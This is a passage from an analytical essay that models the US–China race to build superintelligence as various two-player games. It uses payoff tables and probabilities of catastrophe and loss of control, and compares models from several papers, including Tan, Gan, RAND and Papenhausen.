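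But that comfort shrinks as S gets worse, and another example in the same paper sets a much stricter condition for restraint. In it, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. A Chinese superintelligence would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance, which the example treats as equally bad. The United States then races, since 10% is less than 20%. Inspectors would have to bring the chance of a Chinese breakout below 10% before restraint made sense.

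Katzke and Futerman disagree with Aschenbrenner most directly about whether a state could dash for superintelligence in secret. They think this would be hard because it would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see and which inspectors could tell apart from those used for most civilian AI. They doubt that arms control could work for AI in general, because its military and civilian uses are nearly impossible to separate. They also admit that a superintelligence project would become harder to detect if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

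The other weak point is the claim that a mutual truce (R) is worth more to a state than racing while its rival holds back (T). Katzke and Futerman say that any non-negligible chance of war, loss of control or political breakdown is enough to make both states prefer a truce. That follows if states want only to survive. A government that also wanted supremacy would accept some danger to get it, so T could rise above R again. Even a government that wanted only to survive might race if it expected the truce to collapse eventually and thought that winning now would remove the threat for good.

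An article in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the more evenly matched two states are. Aschenbrenner agrees that a tight race is the most dangerous kind, since a two-month lead leaves no margin for safety, but he concludes that the United States must pull further ahead. Both sides accept that a close race worsens P, the payoff when both states race, but this doesn't settle whether either state would keep to a truce when it had a chance to cheat.

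In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, Babic and Wong (2026) find a trust dilemma without assuming anything about superintelligence. They argue that a race needs a prize that only one side can enjoy, whereas anyone can run the AI models that the Chinese company DeepSeek releases openly. Both countries also gain from trade and from avoiding mistakes such as an escalation based on an exaggerated threat, so they compare the situation to a stag hunt. Their argument is plausible for chips, commercial models and safety standards. It does not apply to the race that worries Aschenbrenner, because a state that could permanently dominate its rivals would hold a prize that its rivals could not share. Babic and Wong's case for R above T therefore fails if superintelligence gives a decisive advantage, while Katzke and Futerman's case assumes that it does.

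Martin and Kelly's case for mutual restraint, which fits a trust dilemma, also requires that each state prefer mutual restraint to racing while the other holds back (R above T). A defender of the prisoner's dilemma could agree that each state prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing, but still deny that either would stick to restraint.

### The missing case for chicken

Few authors describe the AI race itself as a game of chicken. Babic and Wong compare it to the scene in the 1955 film *Rebel Without a Cause* in which two teenagers drive towards a cliff, but only to argue that AI is not that kind of contest.

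A case for chicken is nonetheless easy to build from other people's arguments. It requires T to be above R, so a lone racer must be reasonably safe, and S to be above P, so a second racer must add so much danger that a state would rather let its rival win. Most of this case can be found in Aschenbrenner, who thinks a country with a two-year lead can slow down at critical moments, while two countries in a close race would abandon caution and might bring the world to the brink of self-destruction. A reader who accepts all that but fears Chinese dominance less than he does would conclude that the race is a game of chicken. Aschenbrenner does not, because he thinks that if America and its allies lose, "we risk it all".

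At least one participant in an earlier race ranked S above P. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton on the possibility that the first atomic test would set fire to the atmosphere. Compton thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. Katzke and Futerman call this position extreme, and the states they describe would not share it, because those states count domination as a worst case alongside extinction.

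*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) helps to show how much danger the second racer has to add. It grew out of an event at which some participants objected to the label of prisoner's dilemma, and it models two players who can each press a button that starts recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors. The game changes with the size of the risk and with whether the risks of two presses add up. A simple scoring reproduces its results. Pressing is worth 1 to whoever presses, the harm falls on both players, and if nobody presses both get 0. The last row is an extra case, in which two presses do far more than twice the harm of one:

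| Harm to each player | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 for each press | 3/4 | 0 | 1/2 | −1/4 | Deadlock |
| 3/4 for each press | 1/4 | 0 | −1/2 | −3/4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3/2 for each press | −1/2 | 0 | −2 | −3/2 | Harmony |
| 3/2 in total, for one press or two | −1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | −3/2 | Trust dilemma |
| 1/2 for one press, 2 for two | 1/2 | 0 | −1 | −1/2 | Chicken |

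Chicken can't arise in this game if every press does the same harm, because T is above R only when a press does less than 1 harm, and S is above P only when it does more than 1. Chicken appears when the first press does less than 1 and the second adds more than 1. In the AI race, that could happen if competition causes most of the danger, because rivals skip precautions that a lone developer would take. If most of the danger comes from superintelligence itself, however many states are building it, chicken is a poor description.

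Some warnings that resemble chicken fail this test. Mateusz quotes the argument that the contest is a "suicide race" in which both sides lose massively if either one crosses the finish line. A lone racer would destroy itself along with its rival, so, unlike in chicken, it has no reason to want T.

The most direct reply to the chicken view is that governments fear defeat more than ruin. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* places Washington and Beijing in a "suicide region", where both know the technology may destroy them but each is more afraid that the other will get it first. That puts P above S even when the risk is high. The article then argues that ignoring the risk is rational, because all countries share the risk of extinction while only the winner gets the prize. But a state that joins the race bears its part of any danger it adds. Suppose a lone Chinese project carried a 50% chance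 of ruin. If American entry raised that to 51%, the United States would lose little by racing. If it raised the chance to 90%, racing would make sense only for a government willing to accept 40 extra percentage points of risk to avoid being dominated.

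## How do risk and reward combine to decide which game it is?

Whether 40 extra percentage points of risk are worth accepting to avoid domination depends on how much worse a catastrophe would be than domination. A model with five numbers can make that comparison exact, along with the comparison between racing alone and mutual restraint. W is what a state gains by dominating its rival, L is what it loses if the rival dominates it, and D is what it loses in a catastrophe that falls on both. All three are positive, and mutual restraint counts as 0. The one-racer risk, p1, is the probability of catastrophe when one state races, and the two-racer risk, p2, is the probability when both do.

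The model is an illustration and its inputs are invented. It assumes that a lone racer dominates its rival unless a catastrophe happens, that two racers are equally likely to win, and that a catastrophe wipes out whatever the winner would have gained. Each payoff is then an average of the possible results, weighted by how likely they are:

| Outcome | Payoff to the state | In words |
|---|---|---|
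| R (mutual restraint) | 0 | Nobody dominates and there is no catastrophe |
| T (racing alone) | (1 − p1)W − p1D | The state dominates, unless its own race ends in catastrophe |
| S (restraining alone) | −(1 − p1)L − p1D | The rival dominates, unless the rival's race ends in a catastrophe that hits the state too |
| P (mutual racing) | (1 − p2)(W − L)/2 − p2D | Without a catastrophe, the state has an even chance of gaining W or losing L |

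Only the proportions between W, L and D matter, because doubling all three doubles every payoff and leaves their order unchanged. If W is 1, D is how many times larger the harm from a catastrophe is than the benefit of dominance.

### When each comparison flips

A state whose rival holds back compares T with 0. Racing alone stops paying when

p1D > (1 − p1)W.

The left side is the expected loss from catastrophe and the right side is the expected gain from dominance. If p1 is 10%, dominance is nine times as likely as catastrophe, so the state prefers to hold back only if D is more than nine times W.

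L does not appear in this condition because a rival that holds back does not dominate anyone. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an essay by Vaughn Papenhausen, who teaches philosophy, reaches the same conclusion using a model in which the risk is the same whether one side races or both do. In that model, fear of losing, however strong, can't turn the trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma.

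A state whose rival races compares S with P. Written out, S is above P when

−(1 − p1)L − p1D > (1 − p2)(W − L)/2 − p2D.

Collecting the D terms on the left gives

(p2 − p1)D > (1 − p1)L + (1 − p2)(W − L)/2.

The left side is the expected loss from joining the race, which is the added risk of catastrophe multiplied by the loss it would cause. The right side is the expected gain from joining. The state avoids the domination it would otherwise suffer with probability 1 − p1, and instead has an even chance of winning or losing. If W equals L, that even chance averages to zero, and the right side becomes (1 − p1)L.

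The risk that the rival creates alone cancels out, because the state faces it either way. If p2 equals p1, the left side is zero, and however bad a catastrophe would be, it gives a state no reason to stay out of a race its rival has already joined.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) formalizes this "suicide region". Two states compete to deploy artificial general intelligence, and whoever deploys first takes nearly all of the prize. If the system is misaligned, both suffer the same loss. Because that loss is the same whether a state goes first or second, it cancels when the state compares the two. Suppose that deploying has a cost of 1, the chance of a safe system is 80% and the loser gets nothing. By Tan's formulas, each state will deploy once the prize is worth more than 1.25, whatever the size of the catastrophe. Yet deployment has a positive expected value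 only if the prize is worth more than 3.75 when the catastrophe is a loss of 10, and more than 26.25 when it is a loss of 100. The suicide region is the range between the two thresholds, where states deploy even though they expect to lose by it, and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

Tan treats the rival's acceleration as given, so the comparison leaves out mutual restraint. The result also requires that a state cannot lower the risk by holding back. If a second racer adds risk, the loss no longer cancels completely, and a large enough D can keep a state out of the race.

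The same assumption explains why Abraham and colleagues find only two plausible games. In their model, both countries lose c if either one accelerates, and they lose no more if both do. The first country to succeed gets A, the other gets B, and x is the chance that a country that holds back beats one that accelerates. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and a trust dilemma if it is smaller. With A at 10, B at 2 and x at 0.3, the race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma when c rises above 1.6.

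In their appendix, they call the conditions for chicken generally unrealistic, partly because the slower country would have to be more likely to win. That conclusion depends on the fixed cost. They acknowledge as a limitation that the game would change if two accelerating countries created more risk than one.

*Against racing to AGI* considers the same problem as an objection to its own argument. If a rival is already racing, joining might add only slightly to the danger while greatly reducing the rival's chance of dominance. The paper replies that no rival is certain to race, and it takes no position on what a state should do if one were.

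### Which comparison flips first

When D is small, a state is in a prisoner's dilemma or, if W is larger than L, possibly in deadlock. As D rises, the prisoner's dilemma turns into a trust dilemma if T falls below R first, and into chicken if S rises above P first. Once T is below R and S is above P, the game is harmony.

When W equals L, both conditions have the same right-hand side, so the larger of p1 and p2 − p1 determines which is met first. If p2 is more than double p1, meaning the second racer adds more risk than the first, the prisoner's dilemma gives way to chicken. If p2 is less than double p1, it gives way to the trust dilemma. If p2 is exactly double p1, it gives way directly to harmony.

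Two cases, both with W and L set at 1, illustrate the two paths. In the first, p1 is 5% and p2 is 20%, so racing alone is fairly safe but competition makes racing much more dangerous. S rises above P when D exceeds 0.95/0.15, or about 6.3, but T falls below R only when D exceeds 0.95/0.05, or 19.

| p1 = 5%, p2 = 20% | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D = 3 | 0.80 | 0 | −0.60 | −1.10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
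| D = 10 | 0.45 | 0 | −2.00 | −1.45 | Chicken |
| D = 25 | −0.30 | 0 | −5.00 | −2.20 | Harmony |

In the other case, a single racer already creates most of the danger, with p1 at 10% and p2 at 15%. T falls below R when D exceeds 0.90/0.10 = 9, and S rises above P when D exceeds 0.90/0.05 = 18.

| p1 = 10%, p2 = 15% | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D = 3 | 0.60 | 0 | −0.45 | −1.20 | Prisoner's dilemma |
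| D = 12 | −0.30 | 0 | −1.80 | −2.10 | Trust dilemma |
| D = 25 | −1.60 | 0 | −3.75 | −3.40 | Harmony |

Two governments could agree that a catastrophe would be 12 times as bad as dominance would be good (D = 12) and still be in different games if they disagreed about how much of the danger comes from competition. At that value of D, the first set of risks gives chicken and the second gives a trust dilemma, even though mutual racing is less dangerous in the second.

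The incentive to race also varies widely within each game. Just inside the chicken range, at D = 7, each state races with a probability of 86% in the mixed equilibrium. That probability falls to 45% at D = 10 and 3% at D = 18. In the trust dilemma, a state at D = 10 should race if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that its rival will. This threshold rises to 50% at D = 12 and 94% at D = 17. A state therefore needs almost complete assurance that its rival won't race when the trust dilemma is close to the prisoner's dilemma, but very little when it is close to harmony.

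W and L need not be equal. A larger L makes it harder for S to exceed P and has no effect on T, so a state that fears being dominated more than it wants to dominate is more likely to pass through a trust dilemma than through chicken. A larger W makes deadlock possible, where mutual racing is worth more than mutual restraint. With W at 2, L at 1 and the first set of risks, this happens when D is below 2.

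*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) contains a game that stops being a deadlock in this way. In each round, the payoffs for T, P, R and S are 2.4, 2, 1 and 0.6, so two players do better if both choose the unsafe option than if both choose the safe one. Unsafe choices also build up a risk of a large loss at the end. If that risk can exceed about 13%, two players who are always safe earn more in total than two who are always unsafe, though the unsafe option remains tempting in every round.

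Catastrophic risk has a similar effect in Root's series of models of the United States and China. Powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes each make the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds existential risks that build up over time.

### How other models compare

*Against racing to AGI* adjusts the payoffs by hand, starting from a prisoner's dilemma in which T, R, P and S are 4, 3, 2 and 0. The dangers of a race lower P from 2 to 1, which leaves the order unchanged. Doubts about whether the winner could dominate then lower T from 4 to 3, level with R, so racing is no longer always the better choice. To get chicken, P would have to fall below S, which stays at 0 throughout. The paper mentions that extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance but sets the point aside. In the five-number model, that difference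 and a large added risk are the two things that could push P below S.

Roussel and colleagues come closest to giving the two conditions under which the game changes. They calculate how bad a loss of control must be, as a multiple of the value of a safe win, for a state to pause when its rival pauses, and how bad for it to pause when its rival races. In their model, a racer that wins causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, and a state that pauses may still win. For two evenly matched states, with the winner taking everything and little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. Between them, each state prefers to pause only if its rival does, so the game is a trust dilemma.

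With their numbers, a second racer adds very little risk. A lone racer wins about 82% of the time, so the chance of catastrophe is about 12%. With two racers it is 15%, an increase of less than three percentage points. That is far short of doubling the danger and, as expected, the trust dilemma comes before harmony. When the technology is more uncertain, racing gives less of an advantage and the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 2.2.

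### What the five numbers leave out

The model gives both states the same payoffs and the same risks, but a government may think its own project is safer than its rival's. This belief gives it an extra reason to race, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". The premium equals the harm from a catastrophe multiplied by the difference in safety. Suppose American officials think that the risk of catastrophe would be 30% if China raced alone, but 20% if the United States joined in, because a safer American project might win. In their view, joining would lower the risk by 10 percentage points. The worse a catastrophe would be, the more reason they would have to race, and no value of D could make S better than P for them.

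States also choose how fast to go, which a game with two options cannot capture. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms pick any speed between a pause and a full race and change it at any moment. They think their results may also apply to competition between the United States and China. Disaster becomes possible when the more capable firm gets ahead of a safety threshold that advances at a steady rate. If the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not. At middling risk both are equilibria, and at high risk only restraint is. This sequence matches the shift from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma to harmony. In their model, a second firm as capable as the first does not add to the danger.

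In Fudenberg and Koh's equilibrium, the firm behind runs at full speed, while the leader stops at a chosen distance past the safety threshold and waits for the threshold or its rival to catch up. Even while the leader pauses, its existing systems remain dangerous until the threshold reaches them, whereas mutual restraint carries no risk in the five-number model.

T could also depend on how quickly a rival reacts. In the model, the rival stays restrained while a lone racer wins, but a rival that notices may start racing too. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of controls built into computer chips, accounts for the chance that the first state to break an agreement goes on to win, which may be close to 50% with rapid detection. In the first worked case at D = 3, a state that cheated and whose rival responded at once would get about −0.60,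 the payoff from mutual racing, instead of 0.80. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest capabilities for longer, since a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

The five numbers may also depend on one another. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competing firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. If the market is larger than a critical size, the firms race even though success has a negative expected value for them. A change in W could therefore change p1 and p2, although the model here treats the numbers as independent.

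Finally, a state's governing party may have different payoffs from the country as a whole. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American governing party also competes to win the next presidential election, so it may make short-term choices that conflict with the country's long-term interest. A party might refuse a pause that would benefit the country if voters would feel the lost growth before the election but notice the reduced danger only later or never.

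## Does an AI catastrophe need both rivals to race?

In the story of the two drivers, nobody gets hurt unless both drive on. The equivalent in the five-number model is a one-racer risk of zero. Racing alone then always beats mutual restraint, because it brings W for certain, so the trust dilemma never appears. If W equals L, a state whose rival is racing prefers to hold back once D is greater than W/p2. With a two-racer risk (p2) of 20%, that happens when a catastrophe is more than five times as bad as dominance is good. The game is chicken when D is above W/p2 and a prisoner's dilemma when it is below.

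AI may not work like this. Katja Grace, writing in Time in 2023, compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person sprinting can drop everyone into the water. She listed several factors that change the game, including how much the danger rises if additional parties speed up. In the model, this is the added risk, p2 − p1. Its size depends on how the dangers from two racers combine. A single racer might create all the danger, each racer might add some, or the rivalry between them might create most of it.

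### If one racer is enough

In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Papenhausen assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat any later one or stop it from being built. Only the winner's system then matters. If every racer is equally careless, p2 equals p1, and a state that joins its rival's race adds nothing to the expected loss from catastrophe. The expected gain from joining is

(1 − p1)(W + L)/2,

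which is positive unless catastrophe is certain. Suppose p1 and p2 are both 50%, W and L are both 1, and D is 1,000. Restraining alone is worth −500.5 and racing is worth −500. The state races for the sake of half a point, in a contest that it expects to be ruinous either way. Chicken and harmony are both impossible here. As D rises, the prisoner's dilemma turns into a trust dilemma and stays one.

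In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a second racer adds some risk, but never more than the first. A lone racer that is evenly matched with its rival wins at least half the time, so it creates at least half the danger there would be if both raced. None of the model's four types of outcome is chicken. The threshold formulas rule it out at every capability gap, since a state could have the chicken ranking only if it benefited from losing control.

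The model stops when one state builds superintelligence, but the other might carry on and build its own. That would change both the probability of losing control and each state's choice.

### If each racer adds its own risk

In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace describes cities that each haul a wooden horse through their own gates, hoping for treasure and not knowing whether it holds enemy agents, so each horse adds a chance of disaster. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model developers that divide computing power between performance and safety, and compare the case where any developer can cause a disaster with the case where only the winner can. If two developers each have a 90% chance of building a safe system, the world is safe 90% of the time when only the winner can cause a disaster, and 81% of the time when each can cause one independently.

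With independent risks, p2 = 1 − (1 − p1)², so the second racer adds p1(1 − p1). That is always a little less than p1, because the second racer makes no difference when the first has already caused a catastrophe. If W equals L, chicken requires p2 to be more than twice p1, which is impossible with independent risks. T falls below R when D exceeds W(1 − p1)/p1, and S rises above P when D exceeds W/p1, so the two thresholds are always W apart. At a one-racer risk of 10%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when D is below 9W, a trust dilemma only when D is between 9W and 10W, and harmony when D is above 10W.

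Papenhausen makes a similar point in a reply to a reader. If a loser's misaligned system can still cause doom, the game becomes harmony above some level of risk, and that level depends on how likely the loser's system is to cause doom. Suppose D is 9W and W equals L. Under the winner-only rule, the game is a prisoner's dilemma below a 10% risk and a trust dilemma above it. With independent risks, harmony begins at about 11%, or at about 22% if the loser finishes its own system only half the time.

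Chicken can appear if a state wants dominance more than it fears being dominated. Let L be half of W and keep p1 at 10%, which makes p2 19%. Joining the race now protects the state from something less terrible. The condition for S above P simplifies to

0.1D > L + 0.9(W − L)/2 = 0.725W,

so it holds when D exceeds 7.25W. T stays above R until D reaches 9W. Between 7.25W and 9W the game is chicken:

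| W = 1, L = 0.5, p1 = 10%, p2 = 19% | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D = 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.55 | Deadlock |
| D = 4 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.56 | −0.85 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| D = 8 | 0.10 | 0 | −1.32 | −1.25 | Chicken |
| D = 10 | −0.10 | 0 | −1.70 | −1.45 | Harmony |

The game is chicken only within a narrow range of risk. At D = 8, a state gains 0.10 by racing against a restrained rival and 0.07 by restraining itself against a racing one. If the one-racer risk were 9% instead of 10%, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and at 12% it would be harmony. No government could estimate the risk that precisely. Independent risks produce chicken only if L/W is below (1 − p1)/(1 + p1), which falls from about 0.82 at a one-racer risk of 10% to one third at 50%. They therefore never produce chicken for a government that fears a rival's supremacy more than it wants its own.

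### If rivalry creates most of the risk

The analysis so far assumes that each developer is equally careless with or without competition. The strongest argument that the race is a game of chicken drops that assumption, because competition can make developers less careful, as Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman argued in 2016.

Jensen and colleagues come close to modelling a careful lone racer by making computing power cheaper for one of two developers. Where safety gets much harder as systems become more capable, a modest discount makes a disaster more likely. But as the price approaches zero, the probability of a safe outcome approaches 100%, because the other developer can barely compete and the favoured one can spend its cheap resources on safety. This holds whether disasters can come from every developer or only from the winner, provided the favoured developer loses something in a disaster.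 Otherwise it has no reason to spend on safety. The rival never leaves the contest, so the model approaches the case of a lone racer without reaching it.

Rivalry could account for a very large part of the danger. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies that each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three stand to gain, and their finishing order determines how they split a commercial prize. The contest covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing companies complete this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared rule on research spending would lengthen it to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1%.

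The companies go faster than the common rule because each counts only its own part of the harm it risks and each wants to beat the others to the prize. Of these two causes, removing the contest for the prize first closes more than 90% of the gap, which puts the chance of catastrophe at about 11% or less. Slowing down helps because safety research accumulates. In Gan's baseline, a year of it cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. If researchers learned nothing from the extra time, a slower developer would just be exposed to the danger for longer.

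These numbers describe a hypothetical scenario. Gan took the 75% chance of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would put half their computing power into research. A strong rivalry effect is therefore partly built in. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, removing the contest first closes 69% of the gap. The result also depends on the order of the calculation. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65% of the gap in the high-risk case and 44% in the low-risk one.

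As a rough illustration, suppose two racing states face Gan's 75% chance of catastrophe, and a state racing alone takes as much care as Gan's companies do under the common rule. If W equals L, the race is chicken whenever D is between about 1.4 and 23 times W. Most views of how bad a catastrophe would be, short of human extinction, could fall in that range.

Competition doesn't need to have so large an effect. How far it must raise the risk to make the game chicken depends on whether the loser's system is also dangerous. Suppose that a lone racer runs a 10% risk and W equals L. If only the winner's system matters, competition has to push each racer's risk above 20%. If each racer can cause a catastrophe independently, competition has to push each racer's risk only to about 10.6%, because two such risks together exceed 20%. If competition raises each of these independent risks to 15%, p2 is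 about 28%, and the game is chicken for any D between about 5W and 9W. An analyst who thinks that the risks are independent and that competition leads to any noticeable corner-cutting is therefore already close to the chicken view.

Even if China held back, American companies would still compete with one another, so the three-way contest in Gan's model could take place entirely inside the United States. In that model, restraint by one company achieves much less than a common rule, because the others slow down only partly. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. According to Gan's model, the accord will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much by going faster.

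If a domestic race is as reckless as an international one, p1 is nearly as high as p2, and the game is again not chicken. The chicken view therefore depends on a government using its lead to slow its own companies down. Aschenbrenner expects the United States to do so if it has a healthy lead. He could be right, since opponents of a moratorium rely heavily on the argument that it would give China an advantage, and that argument would be weaker if China had visibly stopped. But the companies would still have the prize to compete for.

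### The RAND model with a second cost

Abraham and colleagues found no realistic case of chicken, and their payoffs show why. Coming first brings A, coming second brings B, a slower country beats one that accelerates with probability x, and both pay c if either accelerates. Two countries that make the same choice are equally likely to win. Then

R = (A + B)/2
T = (1 − x)A + xB − c
S = xA + (1 − x)B − c
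P = (A + B)/2 − c

Write g for (0.5 − x)(A − B), the average gain from going faster before counting any risk. A country that accelerates against a slow rival raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x. A country that accelerates against a fast rival raises it from x to 0.5. The improvement is the same, so g is the same in both situations, and

T − R = g − c
P − S = g.

The loss c drops out of the second line because a country whose rival is accelerating suffers it whatever the country does. This produces the two "worlds", a prisoner's dilemma when g is greater than c and a trust dilemma when g is smaller. In both, a country accelerates if its rival does, even if c is a million times larger than A.

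Chicken needs S above P, so g would have to be negative, and it needs T above R, so c would have to be lower still. Reckless development would therefore have to benefit the world. The appendix's other route to chicken, which needs no negative cost, fails. It assumes that the slower country is more likely to win and that coming second is better than coming first, but g is then the product of two negative numbers and so positive, which puts the countries back in one of the two worlds. The conclusion that chicken is unrealistic is right for this model, and the case for it is stronger than the appendix suggests.

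This result depends on the fixed cost c, however, which the countries pay even when the cautious one wins. That treats a reckless programme as equally dangerous whether it wins or loses. Suppose instead that the countries pay only if the winner accelerated. The expected cost is then (1 − x)c with one accelerator and c with two, so the second adds xc. Since x is below one half, the second adds less than the first. Chicken is still impossible, but harmony is now possible. With A at 10, B at 2 and x at 0.2, g is 2.4. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when c is below 3, a trust dilemma when c is between 3 and 12, and harmony when c is above 12.

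To include the extra risk from a second racer, which the RAND model leaves out, let the cost be c1 when one country accelerates and c2 when both do. Now

T − R = g − c1
S − P = (c2 − c1) − g.

Chicken requires both to be positive, so c1 must be less than g and the added cost, c2 − c1, must be more than g. A lone racer must do less damage than speed is worth, and a second must do more. Using the same A, B and x, so that g is again 2.4, the model can produce four different games:

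| c1 | c2 | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 | 6 | 4 | 2.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1 | 5 | 7.4 | 6 | 1 | 2.6 | Chicken |
| 3 | 5 | 5.4 | 6 | 1 | 0.6 | Trust dilemma |
| 3 | 6 | 5.4 | 6 | 0 | 0.6 | Harmony |

In the chicken row, each country races with a probability of about 47% in the mixed equilibrium, so both race about 22% of the time. The trust dilemma has the same c2 as chicken, 5, so two analysts could agree on how dangerous an all-out race would be and still put the two countries in different games. They would disagree about whether the harm from one country racing alone is 1 or 3.

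The RAND report's c covers several dangers, including people misusing AI to make weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, and instability between great powers that ends in conflict. These dangers probably differ in whether they need both states to race. One careless developer is enough for misuse. Instability looks more like the game of chicken, where a collision needs both drivers to keep going, since two crash programmes under mutual suspicion seem likelier to end in war than one. But Katzke and Futerman argue that a single project could provoke an attack, in which case even instability doesn't need two racers.

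### Why catastrophe cancels in Tan's model

The cancellation in Tan's model comes from comparing two payoffs. Let V be the value of a safe system to the state that deploys it, k the cost of deploying, a the chance that the system is safe, and D the loss to each state if it isn't. Tan also lets the follower keep a share of the prize, but expects that share to be close to zero. With a share of exactly zero, the payoffs are

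Deploying first: aV − (1 − a)D − k
Letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − a)D.

The term (1 − a)D is in both payoffs, so the state deploys first whenever V > k/a, whatever the size of D. Deploying is better than having no AI at all only when V > (k + (1 − a)D)/a. The suicide region lies between these two thresholds, where the state deploys even though it would be better off if no AI existed. Tan notes that adding more racers would not make D affect the decision, because it cancels between any two of them.

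Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. A state that strikes first risks retaliation, with a loss of D, if it fails to destroy the other side's weapons. If it waits, the status quo continues and its payoff is zero. It therefore strikes only if V > (k + (1 − a)D)/a, where a is now the chance that the strike succeeds. Deterrence works because a more destructive war raises that threshold. Deploying an AI system has a positive expected payoff above the same threshold, so a nuclear standoff of this kind has no suicide region.

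The writer Hunter Ash, whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes at length, contrasts artificial general intelligence with nuclear weapons. A state can build nuclear weapons and not use them, but with artificial general intelligence, he writes, "Making it and 'firing' it are the same action." A state that has held back has nothing to retaliate with once its rival's system works.

But Tan's two formulas also differ in what the rival does if the state waits: in the nuclear formula it does not strike, while in the AI formula it deploys. Papenhausen's version of the nuclear game allows for a rival that strikes. If the rival attacks, the state gets −5 for holding its fire and −4 for striking as well, because it might destroy some of the weapons aimed at it, so it prefers to strike. Conversely, if an AI rival would hold back when the state does, waiting is worth zero, and the state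 should deploy only above the higher threshold, where D counts in full.

Even against a rival that is certain to go ahead, the cancellation needs the rival's system to be just as dangerous whether or not the state competes. Tan's own assumptions about safety make that doubtful. The chance of a safe system rises with the time spent on safety research, following the curve 1 − e^(−λt), where t is that time and λ is how fast researchers learn. A rival that no longer has to hurry could spend longer. Let b be the chance that its system is safe if the state drops out. The state then deploys first only if

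V > (k + (b − a)D)/a.

If b equals a, this is Tan's result, and if b is 100%, it is the nuclear one. Tan's saviour premium is the case in which b is less than a. With k at 1 and a at 80%, the value of V above which a state deploys is:

| If the state waits | D = 10 | D = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The rival's system is safe 80% of the time (b = a) | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| The rival takes more care, and its system is safe 95% of the time | 3.1 | 20 |
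| No catastrophe happens (the nuclear standoff) | 3.75 | 26.25 |

On Tan's curve, getting from 80% to 95% takes a little under twice as much time. With that much extra care, most of the deterrent effect of a catastrophe returns. The extra care would also change Tan's conclusion about "warning shots", smaller AI disasters that alarm governments without ending the contest. Tan expects them to fail because a higher estimate of D doesn't change the threshold. But if a state's withdrawal makes its rival more careful, a higher D gives that state a reason to withdraw.

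The same numbers can produce chicken. Suppose V is 10 and D is 100, and any state without a competitor takes the extra care. Racing alone is then worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 − 1 = 3.5, more than the 0 from mutual restraint. Letting the rival race alone is worth −5. If both race, the first to deploy gets −13 and the other gets −20. The payoffs therefore rank T, R, S, P, from best to worst.

Whether a rival would slow down depends on what it can see of the other side's progress. Tan argues that if reliable inspections confirmed that the other side was far from being able to deploy, the leader would have a temporary monopoly and could put safety first. Near the end of the race, monitoring has the opposite effect. A lagging state that sees its rival approaching deployment may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing for good, and a leader that expects this has no time to be careful. One state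 dropping out is therefore likely to reduce the risk most if it happens early, while the other still has years to use.

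## At what odds of misalignment does the game change?

The earlier examples mostly fixed the odds of catastrophe and varied the harm, D. A government is more likely to start with some idea of how bad losing control of AI would be, and ask how likely that must be before racing stops making sense.

Papenhausen gives the simplest answer in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, where only the winner's system matters and the probability of catastrophe, p, is therefore the same with one racer or two. A state prefers mutual restraint to racing alone when

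p > W/(W + D).

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below this crossover and a trust dilemma above it. The crossover is 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as dominance is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Papenhausen finds a ratio of 99 plausible and considers nine fairly conservative, because a catastrophe would mean the complete loss of human control and probably extinction. Hunter Ash had written that deterrence can't work unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". A crossover of 50% is correct only for a state that thinks a catastrophe is as bad as dominance is good.

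One reader objected that the gain from dominance could exceed the loss from a catastrophe, since the winner might shape the whole future according to its values. If W were twice D, the crossover would be 67%. Papenhausen's 10% therefore depends as much on a judgement about values as on arithmetic.

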